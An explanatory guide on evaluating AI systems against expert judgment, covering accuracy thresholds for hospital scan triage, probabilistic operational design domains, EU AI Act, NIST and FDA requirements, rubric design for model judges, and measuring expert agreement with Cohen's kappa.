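An expert who is unsure may widen the range until almost any estimate passes. It helps to ask how far off the estimate could be before someone made a bad decision based on it. For a deck, overestimates and underestimates probably have different consequences. If the estimate is too high, someone may send out a ship whose cargo does not fit, while an estimate that is too low wastes space. The acceptable range therefore need not be symmetrical around the expert's best guess.

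A pass-or-fail range also doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. Estimates of 39% and 90% both miss a range of 30% to 38%, but only the 90% estimate would cause a disaster. A second limit, set at the largest acceptable error, separates the two cases.

### Where the threshold comes from

The hospital still has to justify 95%. One option is to set the threshold at the experts' own performance. Lavazza and Morasca think people would probably be content with a diagnostic system that did as well as a good physician. To use this standard, the hospital would need several of its radiologists to read the same test scans independently, under normal shift conditions. The testers would then compare their readings with what surgery or later scans revealed. If the radiologists find 93% of urgent scans, the threshold might be 93%, or a little lower if the system has other advantages.

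Often nobody measures how well people do the task. Berry's figure of about 99% for people looking for stop signs was a guess, and a threshold based on a guess can be too strict or too lax without anyone noticing. Measured human performance can also be a poor basis for a threshold. If the radiologists find only 70% of urgent scans, a system that matches them will miss 30%. The 70% is a useful measure of how hard the task is for people, but not of what patients need. A system can also match the radiologists' rate while making different errors. The radiologists may miss only faint bleeds, while the system occasionally misses a large one that any of them would have seen immediately. And if two radiologists currently read every scan, a system that replaces both should match their combined performance.

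Another option is to require the system to beat the present process. Suppose nurses at the hospital now mark scans as urgent from the referral form, catching 85% of the urgent ones and wrongly marking 10% of the rest. A system that catches 90% with no more false alarms seems a clear improvement. This comparison is practical because it reflects the choice the hospital faces, but a system can pass it and still fall well short of the best experts.

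Setting a threshold by comparison with the present process requires knowing how well that process works. Hospital records may not show this, since an urgent scan that nobody recognised may never be recorded as a miss. Totals can also mislead. Suppose that, of 100 urgent scans, the nurses miss 15 and the system misses 10, but both miss only two of the same scans. Replacing the nurses with the system would catch 13 scans that the nurses miss, but would miss eight that they catch. Keeping both, and treating a scan as urgent if either flags it, would leave only two misses but produce more false alarms. Testers can measure the overlap only by running both processes on the same scans.

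A poor present process also makes a low bar. To decide how much better the new system should be, the hospital can weigh the costs of the two kinds of error. The expected cost of errors per scan is:

cost = p × (1 − r) × M + (1 − p) × f × A

Here p is the share of scans that are urgent, r is recall, f is the false positive rate, M is the cost of a miss and A is the cost of a false alarm. The first term of the sum is the cost of misses, and the second is the cost of false alarms.

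Suppose that 5% of scans are urgent and that the hospital considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so A is 1 and M is 100. The supplier offers three settings of the same system, which differ in how readily it flags a scan. For every 1,000 scans, the results are:

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about flagging | 90% | 5% | 5 | 47.5 | 547.5 |
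| Middle | 96% | 15% | 2 | 142.5 | 342.5 |
| Flags readily | 99% | 40% | 0.5 | 380 | 430 |

If a miss is counted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the middle setting does the least total harm of the three. Nobody can justify exactly 100, but the middle setting remains the best as long as a miss is between about 32 and 158 times as bad as a false alarm. To choose it, the radiologists only need to agree that the true figure lies in that range.

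The formula also gives a threshold once the hospital sets a maximum cost. By the same calculation, the nurses' marking costs 845 per 1,000 scans, and the hospital wants to reduce this to at most 400. With a false positive rate of 15%, false alarms account for 142.5, which leaves 257.5 for misses, or about 2.6 missed scans out of 50. Recall must therefore be at least 94.9%, which the hospital rounds to 95%.

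This calculation assumes that 5% of scans are urgent, so a hospital with a different share of urgent scans would need to redo it. It also treats the hundredth false alarm of the day as no worse than the first, although staff who see too many may start to ignore the flags, and then a correctly flagged scan can wait as long as a missed one. Finally, it adds together harms to different people, since a miss hurts the patient and a false alarm takes up the radiologist's time. Choosing the ratio therefore means deciding how much weight to give each person's interests, and a data scientist should not make that decision alone by accepting a default setting.

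Sometimes a law or contract has already set the limit. Using that limit saves argument and may be compulsory, but it still needs checking, because someone may have written it for another measure or population. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example of how a contractual figure can fail. A supplier promises that a system for telling dogs from cats in photographs will be right 90% of the time in Germany. The system recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The customer hires two experienced testers, who use 1,000 images each. The first picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%, while the second picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so a sample in that proportion would give 90.7%. The supplier has kept its promise, but the second tester would report that it had not.

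### Specifying the scope

Both of Wiesbrock's testers stayed within the scope, since every image showed a dog or a cat, but the contract did not specify the proportion of each. A scope therefore has to state which conditions the system will encounter and how often.

The hospital can easily get the proportions right by testing on consecutive scans from recent months. This does not work for a system that nobody has used yet, or whose real inputs are hard to collect. Wiesbrock's main case is obstacle detection for driverless trains. Engineers usually describe the operational design domain with an ontology, a structured list of the things that may occur, their attributes and the relations between them. For a train, these include the track, signals, road crossings, the weather and nearby people or objects. An ontology can exclude impossible combinations, but it cannot express tendencies, such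 as summer usually being warmer than winter.

Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the list, which makes it a "probabilistically extended ontology". The modeller states how often each condition occurs on its own, such as fog in 10% of cases, and separately describes how conditions depend on each other. Algorithms then work out how often each combination occurs. The more obvious approach is to enter the probability of each condition given the conditions it depends on, but for a complex domain these tables become unmanageable, and one change to the list forces changes throughout.

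Whether a system passes can depend on how often conditions occur together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is fog 10% of the time and darkness 40% of the time. The system detects 99% of obstacles in clear daylight, 95% in fog or darkness alone, and 70% in both together. If fog is equally likely by day and by night, fog and darkness occur together 4% of the time, and the system detects 96.2% of obstacles overall. If fog occurs only at night, they occur together 10% of the time, and the system detects only 94.9%. With a threshold of 95%, the system passes in the first case and fails in the second, even though fog and darkness are each as common in both.

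With such a model, testers can draw test cases in realistic proportions and work out how many they need for a given threshold and level of confidence. They can also correct earlier results, as the two testers could have done by weighting their results for dogs and cats. Wiesbrock suggests that the model could also serve as a requirements document, in which customers state the conditions they expect and the quality they require. Developers and testers could then work from it independently and get comparable figures.

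This would be an improvement on a list of conditions, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Train drivers and weather records can provide some of them. For others, such as how often a person lies on the track at night, the modeller may have little evidence, and any error directly distorts the measured performance. The corrections also assume that the system performs equally well throughout each category. If it recognises most dogs but few puppies, the category "dog" is too coarse. Wiesbrock uses this assumption to decide when the modeller can stop subdividing categories.

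A test set with realistic proportions also contains few examples of rare conditions. A condition that occurs once in 1,000 cases will appear about once in a representative test of 1,000, however dangerous it is. Testers should collect extra cases of rare, dangerous conditions and give them their own threshold, as the hospital did for small bleeds. They can then give these cases less weight when they calculate the overall figure.

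A scope also needs limits on input quality, and "no poor images" is too vague. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) derives the limit from human perception. Its rule is that a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the system's either. The researchers altered images in eight common ways and tested about 2,000 participants to find how much alteration people could tolerate. A program can check the resulting requirement automatically, and the researchers applied it to 13 image classifiers.

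For the cargo-deck system, this approach would mean adding increasing amounts of artificial fog to clear photographs until the expert could no longer give a useful range. Photographs with less fog than that would be in scope, and the developers could not blame the weather for errors on them. The participants should know the task. For example, only a radiologist can say when a blurred scan becomes unreadable. Human perception is a questionable limit where a camera or scanner picks up things that people cannot see, because the system might then work safely on images that the expert cannot read.

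### What standards and laws require

Official texts require many of these decisions but leave the organisation to choose the numbers. The international standard ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, sets out a quality model for AI systems that includes functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision its users need. The standard states that systems based on machine learning do not usually give correct results in all circumstances, so an organisation has to measure how often their results are correct.

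Lavazza and Morasca define functional correctness for AI systems as performance above specified levels on chosen measures. They compare it to a medical test for a pathogen, which people judge by its error rates rather than by how faithfully the manufacturer followed a method. On this view, a system may be correct enough even if its developer set a parameter by mistake, and may not be even if the algorithm was implemented perfectly. An organisation can use this definition to decide what to write down, namely the measures and the levels.

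*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use. *Recital 74*, in the Act's preamble, adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand.

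None of this determines whether 95% is enough. In a checklist for Article 15, the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS treats the suitability of an accuracy threshold as a question that has no simple yes-or-no answer and must be assessed in context. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, points out that one evaluation before release cannot satisfy a rule that covers the whole lifecycle.

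The rule does not apply yet, because an amending regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley reports that this regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and officially published, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still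 in development when AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, issued its own non-binding guide to the accuracy rule. Until that standard appears, providers have to justify their measures and thresholds themselves, which is easier if they recorded their reasons when they chose them.

The United States National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a voluntary method for evaluating AI systems in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), where TEVV means test, evaluation, verification and validation. The document is an initial public draft from 7 August 2026, and the comment period closed on 6 October. An organisation that follows the draft builds an assessment from "events" and "tools", which produce data about what the organisation wants to measure. The draft contains no standard set of tests that every system must pass.

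*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the four stages. The organisation articulates and organises its objectives, defines and constructs the assessment, applies it and measures the results, and synthesises and interrogates the findings. For the hospital, the first stage would produce the head of radiology's sentence and the second would produce the long criterion.

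Marks, a risk consultant, welcomes this flexibility because he has seen organisations become good at completing assessments that examined the wrong risk. He also highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure when people make it a target. A supplier that knows the hospital will test for 95% recall on head scans may tune the system to those scans and neglect everything else. NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real use, to guard against this.

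The drawback of this flexibility is that the assessment can only be as good as the objectives set at the start. If the hospital's managers had made shortening the queue their objective, they could have completed all four stages without counting missed bleeds.

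## Writing and testing rubrics for free-form outputs

An expert can set an acceptable range for a number, such as the free space on a cargo deck, but nobody can list every acceptable legal memo. Suppose a law firm wants to validate a system that drafts memos for clients who have lost a case and are considering an appeal. A senior lawyer could write a model memo for each test case, but another competent lawyer might rely on a different precedent and still give sound advice. A program that compared the wording would give that lawyer's memo a lower score. In *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, Nagl (2026) reports that scores from ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap, correlated with experts' scores for legal summaries at only 0.13 to 0.21.

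The usual replacement for a single reference answer is a rubric, a list of expert-written points that a marker checks one at a time. The points are often weighted. The marker may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that marks in an expert's place.

### Writing the points

The senior lawyer first lists what a memo on the case must contain, such as the deadline for filing the appeal, and then what must never appear, such as an invented precedent. For *LexRubric*, a set of rubrics for Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their experts six principles for writing rubric points. Each point must be legally correct, relevant to the question, distinct from the other points, limited to one requirement, answerable with yes or no, and checkable from the answer alone. "States the deadline and explains how to file" contains two requirements, so a marker would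 not know how to mark a memo that met only one.

A rubric point also has to specify the correct content. A memo with the wrong date would satisfy "mentions the deadline" but not "gives 14 March as the last day for filing". *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, similarly advises rubric writers to check whether the answer proposes a way to reduce a risk, not just whether it predicts the risk. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives two examples of vague wording, "does not overstate certainty" and "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leave the marker to decide what counts as overstating or appropriate.

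Prohibitions work best when they name a mistake that a plausible answer might contain. For example, *GDP.xlsx* (2026), whose rubrics cover questions about professional spreadsheets, forbids confirming a figure that the workbook contradicts. The rubrics for 39 of its 70 tasks also require every item in a set and forbid any other, so an answer cannot pass by listing everything. Experts can split a rubric into too many points. *FinProBench* (2026), which covers finance, avoids writing one point per fact because a complex task would then need more than 1,000 points.

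A harder problem is that two different answers may both be defensible. In Nagl's example, an exam question has step A, worth four points, and step B, worth six, which arises only if the answer to A is yes. A candidate who argues soundly for "no" never reaches B and can earn at most four points out of ten. Rescaling the total to four would give full marks for a shorter answer. Nagl proposes a separate set of points for each defensible path and would refer unforeseen answers to the examiner. This matters legally in Germany, where examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong.

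### Having a second expert apply them

The person who wrote a rubric knows what each point was meant to say, so someone else has to try it. At the law firm, the lawyer who wrote the rubric and a colleague might mark the same 20 memos separately, then discuss every point on which their verdicts differ. Rewording will not settle a disagreement about the law, but if the wording caused the difference, they rewrite the point and try it on new memos, because they remember what they agreed about the old ones.

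In *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, another expert in the same field reviewed every rubric line by line and returned faulty criteria to their writers. Reading a rubric is quicker than applying it, but some faults show up only in use. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested model judges on a medical criterion that an answer meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. They gave the judges an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One judge explained correctly that the answer failed but then recorded the criterion as met, an error that negative wording makes more likely.

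The firm can also test the rubric by planting errors. For example, it can change the filing date in a sound memo and have someone mark it again. If the marker notices the wrong date but the memo still passes, the rubric gives that error too little weight.

### Weights and vetoes

Suppose the firm's rubric has five points and a pass mark of 70 out of 100. Memo A is excellent except that it gives a filing date a week too late. Memo B gives the right date but omits costs and next steps.

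| Point | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct last day for filing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Identifies the strongest ground of appeal | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Applies that ground to the facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Estimates the cost of appealing | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Tells the client what to do next | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 70 |

Both memos pass, and memo A gets the higher mark. But a client who relies on memo A may lose the right to appeal, which makes the memo's other 80 points worthless, while a phone call could fill the gaps in memo B.

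Giving the deadline more weight helps, but this works for at most three criteria. With a pass mark of 70, missing one criterion can fail an otherwise perfect memo only if that criterion carries more than 30% of the weight, and three such criteria would leave less than 10% for everything else. A veto rule avoids this limit by failing any memo that gives a wrong filing date, whatever its total score. Memo A now fails and memo B still passes. For a missing date, the firm might deduct 20 points instead of applying the veto, since a client who sees no date is more likely to ask for one.

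A total score can be far from the experts' verdict. In a Polish study that Nagl reviews, a model judge graded three model-written judgments for an exam in public-procurement law. Although it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nobody tested whether a veto would have corrected the model judge's results, and it could have done so only if the judge had recognised the errors.

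In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) calculated the largest share of the total score that an answer could keep after failing one core point and meeting all the others. If the deadline is the only core point in the memo rubric, that share is 80%. Across 60 rubrics written by human experts, it averaged 95%. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare weights with importance, the less essential points tended to have heavier weights. However, a language model playing five experts decided which points were essential, so the human experts may have had good reasons for their weights.

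The firm can do the same check with real lawyers by using a formula that Aich and colleagues take from the psychologist C. H. Lawshe. Each of N experts says whether a point is essential, and n is the number who say yes:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the point essential, 0 if half do, and −1 if nobody does. If eight of ten lawyers call the deadline essential, it scores 0.6. If three of ten call the cost estimate essential, it scores −0.4. A heavily weighted point with a low ratio needs an explanation.

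Rubric writers differ in how they treat serious errors. *LexRubric* deducts up to 10 points for each fault, but a long answer can earn those points back elsewhere. *Xpertbench* uses a weighted sum with no veto, so no single error automatically fails an answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of Chinese medical cases, gives no credit to an answer that covers too few points, but a thorough answer with one dangerous sentence can still get credit under that rule. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, comes closer to a veto by labelling failures as critical if they make the work essentially unusable.

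Vetoes, like subgroup thresholds, should be few because each one adds a chance of failing good work by mistake. Five vetoes, each wrongly applied to 5% of sound memos, could fail up to a quarter of them. A lawyer should therefore confirm each veto. Nagl reports that examiners disagree about which errors should fail a memo on their own, so the firm has to agree on its list of vetoes before marking begins.

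### Building rubrics at scale

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is the best-known large example. It contains 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians helped to create it. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a related set, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. Its scoring adjusts for the length of the answer, because length can influence automated marking. Several newer sets cover other kinds of professional work:

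| Rubric set | Field | Tasks | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ClinConsensus* | Medicine in China | 2,500 | 30 |
| *Xpertbench* | Seven professional fields | 1,346 | Mostly 15 to 40 |
| *LexRubric* | Chinese law | 649 | 19 on average |
| *OfficeTown* | Eight professional fields | 406 | About 31 before final selection |
| *GDP.xlsx* | Spreadsheets | 70 | About 11 on average |

*LexRubric* gives the clearest account of the cost. Three legal experts worked on each question, and each was paid $44 to $74 per question. The team paid about $154,000 for 872 questions and kept 649, which comes to roughly $237 per finished question. Applying the rubrics was much cheaper, at about $1.50 per question per expert. Each expert apparently marked six answers per question on about 19 points each. That is over 100 verdicts at little more than a cent each, so the experts may not have read the answers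 closely.

The model judge gave the same verdict as an expert on 79% of the points (a kappa of 0.59, which discounts agreement by chance). On a rubric of 19 points, they would differ on about four points per answer. Some of these differences cancel out over many answers, and the judge and the experts ranked 90% of pairs of systems in the same order. Statistical methods can also use a sample of expert marks to correct a judge's average. Neither the agreement on rankings nor the corrected average fixes the marks on an individual answer, so a client may still receive a memo that was badly marked.

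To save time, *Xpertbench* used a language model to draft each rubric from an expert's reference answer, and experts then rewrote the draft. *FinProBench* derives rubrics for single tasks from a general rubric for the job, and reports that this cut the time per task from about four hours to 35 minutes. Experts who correct a draft may overlook what it leaves out. Nagl points out that a reference answer does not show which steps deserve the most points or which alternatives are equally good.

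Screening can distort a rubric set too. *Xpertbench* excluded tasks that depended on subjective preference, so its scores are weak evidence about such work. *LexRubric* tested its rubrics on small, medium and large versions of one language model. It flagged questions on which the scores clearly contradicted the expected ranking by size, and dropped those whose rubrics still separated the answers poorly after repair. This probably removed many badly written rubric points, but it may also have removed questions on which the larger model really was worse.

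### Why consistent marking is not correct marking

If the law firm had left the deadline out of its rubric, ten markers could agree on every remaining point and all give memo A full marks. Markers can also share a bias. As Nagl notes, two sets of grades can correlate perfectly even though every grade in one set is three points too high. This error doesn't affect the ranking, but it can change who passes.

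*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) studied where agreement between model judges comes from. When three judges each wrote their own rubric for a writing task, their scores had an average correlation of only about 0.24. When each judge instead filled in criteria under five shared headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), the correlation rose to about 0.62. The rise of about 0.38 is roughly three-fifths of the final correlation, and Song and colleagues attribute 62% of the agreement to the shared structure. This test used answers from only two systems.

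Judges with different rubrics measure different things, and a shared rubric is partly meant to produce agreement, so the claim that much of the consensus between judges is an illusion seems too strong. But agreement that comes from the rubric is not evidence that the rubric is right.

In one of their examples, the judges agreed on a wrong verdict. A system had written an investment pitch for a company in China that tutored schoolchildren for profit. The judges gave the pitch more than 9 out of 10 and praised its formatting and growth figures, but none mentioned that China had banned such businesses in 2021. When the researchers told the judges to write down relevant facts about the field before marking, two of them lowered their scores to 6.5 and 3.7, but the third still gave 9.9. The study had no human marks, so it cannot show that this method makes judges more accurate in general. In this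 case, an expert could have written the ban into the rubric.

Having a language model clarify the rubric points that judges disagree on can make the judges agree more with each other without detectably improving their agreement with people. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested this with five judges and three sets of answers that people had already marked, using a model to rewrite the points with the most disagreement. For news summaries, agreement between the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while rewriting other points chosen at random had almost no effect. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021). There was also no detectable gain in agreement with people on medical conversations or everyday dialogue.

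Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses and tests, but in their own version-controlled files, not in an external registry. The medical test was weak because the rewritten points accounted for only 15% of the verdicts. Still, the result for the summaries makes sense. The judges' disagreement showed the model that they read a point in two ways, but not which reading the experts meant. In the memo rubric, the model might define the "strongest" ground of appeal as the one with the most precedents, when the senior lawyer meant the one that this court is most likely to accept. Han and Kim suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear points, and human marks or the original instructions to decide what those points should mean.

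Clearer criteria may do little to reduce disagreement between human markers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The criterion being applied explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, which suggests that rewriting a few bad criteria would not remove most of it, although the figure would be the same if all the criteria were equally unclear. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. A test designer may therefore gain more by adding missing facts to a case than by rewording the rubric, but missing context and ambiguous wording still explained only about 3% of the variation.

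### Can a list capture professional judgment?

Many experts object that a list of criteria misses what makes a piece of work good. A memo may meet every criterion and still be something no partner would send, perhaps because the decisive argument doesn't appear until page six. A partner may see the problem at once but be unable to state it as a rule.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this objection. A language model answered 30 tasks from commercial law practice, with instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work. For each task, a practising lawyer either scored the answers with an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer from each pair. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 67% of the direct comparisons. Rubric scores put the higher level first only 54% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When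 the lawyers' judgments were pooled, the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

These figures probably make rubrics look worse than they are. The better answers were usually longer, and a follow-up test linked about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them to length. Length may be part of the quality, since careful legal work often takes more words. The rubrics also came from an earlier project, and Yang and colleagues cannot rule out that they were a poor match for the qualities the instructions varied, such as depth and nuance. Answers from different levels got the same mark on about three-quarters of the point-by-point comparisons. The lawyers evidently saw a difference that the rubrics did not capture, but the study did not establish that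 the "excellent" answers were more often correct.

Other comparisons give more support to rubrics. Nagl reports that on four American law-school exams, a model judge using the professor's rubric did no better when it compared answers in pairs than when it marked them one at a time. People's overall marks also vary widely. In a German mock exam, the spread between markers was 5.25 points without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one.

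The main reply to the objection is that nobody can audit an unwritten criterion. If a partner rejects a memo on her general impression, the developer does not know what to fix, and the firm cannot check whether she would reject the next memo for the same reason. Preferring one memo to another also does not show that either is acceptable, since both may give the wrong deadline.

The firm can use both methods. One lawyer decides whether she would send each memo, and another marks it with the rubric, so that the overall impression does not influence the marks for individual points. When a memo passes the rubric but the first lawyer would not send it, she has to explain why, and any reason she can put into words becomes a candidate for the next version of the rubric. For merits the rubric does not cover, Nagl suggests reserving up to a tenth of the marks, which a marker may award only with a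 written reason. With a pass mark of 70, those marks could bring a memo that scored 62 on the listed points up to a pass, but not one that scored 55.

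## Building reference answers when experts disagree

The hospital requires its head-scan system to achieve a recall of at least 95% on urgent scans. To check this, testers need to know which scans were urgent, but competent radiologists will disagree about some of them. The measured recall therefore depends on both the system and how the hospital obtains its reference answers.

### Where reference answers come from

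The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls the source of reference answers the "reference standard". Its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, defines this as the "best available representative truth" about each case. Available sources vary widely, and the table ranks five common ones, starting with the one that can usually establish the most.

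| Source | Example | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | A cardholder reports a payment as fraud | What was really the case | Slow, and often known for only some cases |
| Better measurement | A biopsy of a suspicious area on a mammogram | The fact itself, whatever anyone saw in the image | Costly, and rarely done on cases that look normal |
| Panel of experts | Three radiologists read the same scan | What the profession would conclude from that evidence | The members can share a mistake |
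| One expert | The acceptable ranges for the cargo-deck photographs | What that person concluded | Gives no idea how many colleagues would differ |
| Another model | A language model labels the test cases | That two systems agree | Both may have learned the same errors |

This order has exceptions. An outcome is poor evidence if treatment has changed it. If surgeons operate on a bleed in time, the patient may recover completely even though the scan was abnormal. Biopsies are incomplete evidence because doctors mostly take them from patients they already suspect have cancer, so a cancer that nobody suspected counts as healthy tissue unless someone follows the patient for long enough. And some questions can only be answered by professional judgment. For example, a panel of lawyers is the strongest source on whether a legal memo is fit to send.

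A team can also combine sources. The hospital might use surgical findings and later scans for the patients who had them, and a panel for everyone else. It should record the source of each answer, because patients who had surgery differ from the rest.

### How a panel labels cases

A panel needs written instructions, because experts who understand a label differently will disagree even when they see the same thing in the image. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose a format for such instructions, with self-driving cars as their main example. Before labelling begins, the people who need the labels and the people who will supply them fill in a "negotiation card". It covers the system's purpose, the conditions of use, legal and ethical limits, the tools and list of classes, the quality checks, and who may change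 the instructions. They then write separate rules for ordinary cases, difficult cases and cases that labellers should exclude. For the head scans, the rules might be:

- Standard: mark a scan as urgent if it shows fresh bleeding inside the skull.
- Edge case: if old and fresh blood appear together, go by the fresh blood.
- Exception: if the patient moved and the scan is unreadable, mark it "unreadable" and do not guess.

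Peng and colleagues tried the format on an automotive case and compared it with 18 known types of labelling error. This comparison can show that the format covers the known causes of error, but not that labellers who use it make fewer errors.

The experts then label the cases without seeing each other's answers or the system's. An expert who has seen the system's output may be influenced by it, and the test then partly compares the system with itself. Repeating a few cases, as in the Duke study, shows how consistent each expert is.

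Once the labels are in, the team measures agreement and examines the disputed cases. The remedy depends on the cause. If an expert made a slip, the team only needs to correct it. If the instructions were unclear, the team rewrites them and has the affected cases labelled again. If the experts lacked information, such as the patient's earlier scans, the team should supply it where it can. A dispute about the standard, like the Brazilian team's dispute over categories, has to go to whoever owns the standard. In the remaining cases, the evidence supports more than one answer.

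Teams often ask a senior expert to adjudicate disagreements. Adjudication gives every case a single answer, but it does not remove the uncertainty. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, argue that an adjudicator's label is one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently. If two radiologists disagree and a third sides with one of them, two of the three experts support the answer. The team should keep every individual vote, including the adjudicator's, because the final label alone doesn't show whether the experts were unanimous or split.

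### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two radiologists, A and B, each label the same 100 scans:

| | B: urgent | B: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: urgent | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| A: not urgent | 7 | 65 | 72 |
| Total | 27 | 73 | 100 |

They agree on 85 scans, but they would have agreed on many of them by chance. A calls 28% of the scans urgent and B calls 27% urgent. If both had assigned their labels at random at those rates, they would both have said "urgent" 0.28 × 0.27 = 7.6% of the time and "not urgent" 0.72 × 0.73 = 52.6% of the time. That makes an expected agreement of about 60.1%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the experts actually achieved:

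kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose the radiologists again agree on 85 scans and split 8 and 7 on the others, but both say "urgent" for only 3 scans and "not urgent" for 82. Chance agreement is now 81.2%, and kappa falls to 0.20. The drop reflects a real difference, since both radiologists flagged only 3 of the 18 scans that either of them flagged, compared with 20 of 35 in the first example. But someone who saw only the two kappas might conclude that the second pair were careless, even though they disagreed exactly as often as the first, so it is safer to publish the whole table.

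A low kappa also doesn't show whether the experts worked badly or the task was hard. Elangovan and colleagues criticise agreement measures for counting all disagreement as a fault, when some tasks are ambiguous. A high kappa doesn't show that the answers are correct, and neither does consistent marking with a rubric.

### What the FDA asks manufacturers to document

The FDA's draft guidance, issued on 7 January 2025, asks for a record of most of these steps when a manufacturer applies to sell an AI-enabled device. The manufacturer should explain how it established the reference standard, how uncertain that standard is, and how it dealt with unclear or missing results. If clinicians supplied the answers, it should describe:

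- the grading protocol and the information the clinicians received
- how many clinicians took part and what qualifications they had
- how it kept them blind and resolved their disagreements
- how much the clinicians varied, and whether that is within accepted limits for the task.

The FDA recommends that annotators label data without knowing each other's decisions, and it asks for a plan for handling incorrect labels. It also says test data should generally come from different sites than the development data.

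These passages set no minimum panel size or level of agreement. A manufacturer could follow them by reporting that one radiologist had labelled everything, although the FDA might then find the evidence too weak. Disclosure is still useful to buyers, who would otherwise see only an accuracy figure.

The guidance was still a draft in early October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed the final version only on the "B-list" of documents the agency would publish if resources permitted. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. It will still be a recommendation, and manufacturers may use another approach if it meets the law. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which invites comments on evaluation before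 sale and other topics.

### How errors in the reference answers change the score

However carefully a panel works, some of its answers will be wrong. Suppose a system gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 95% of the time, and the reference answers are right 90% of the time. If the two make their errors independently, the system matches the reference when both are right and when both are wrong:

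score = 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

Suppose a reference answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a system answers 95% correctly. If their errors are independent, the system scores 86% against the reference, although it is right more often. Even a perfect system would score only 90%. Testers who know the reference's accuracy can calculate the system's 95% accuracy from its 86% score, but only if the errors are independent.

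Errors in the reference distort measured performance even more when one label is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 head scans are urgent. The reference correctly labels all 50 as urgent but also mislabels 10 normal scans as urgent, so it is right on 99% of the scans. A perfect system flags only 50 of the 60 scans labeled urgent, so its measured recall is 83% and it fails the hospital's 95% criterion.

Shared errors can inflate the score instead. Suppose the reference is wrong on 10 cases out of 100, and a system is wrong on 15, including the same 10. The system matches the reference on the 85 cases that both get right and the 10 that both get wrong, so it scores 95% although its true accuracy is 85%. On the same reference, the better system from the first example scored 86%, so a buyer who compared the two scores would choose the worse system.

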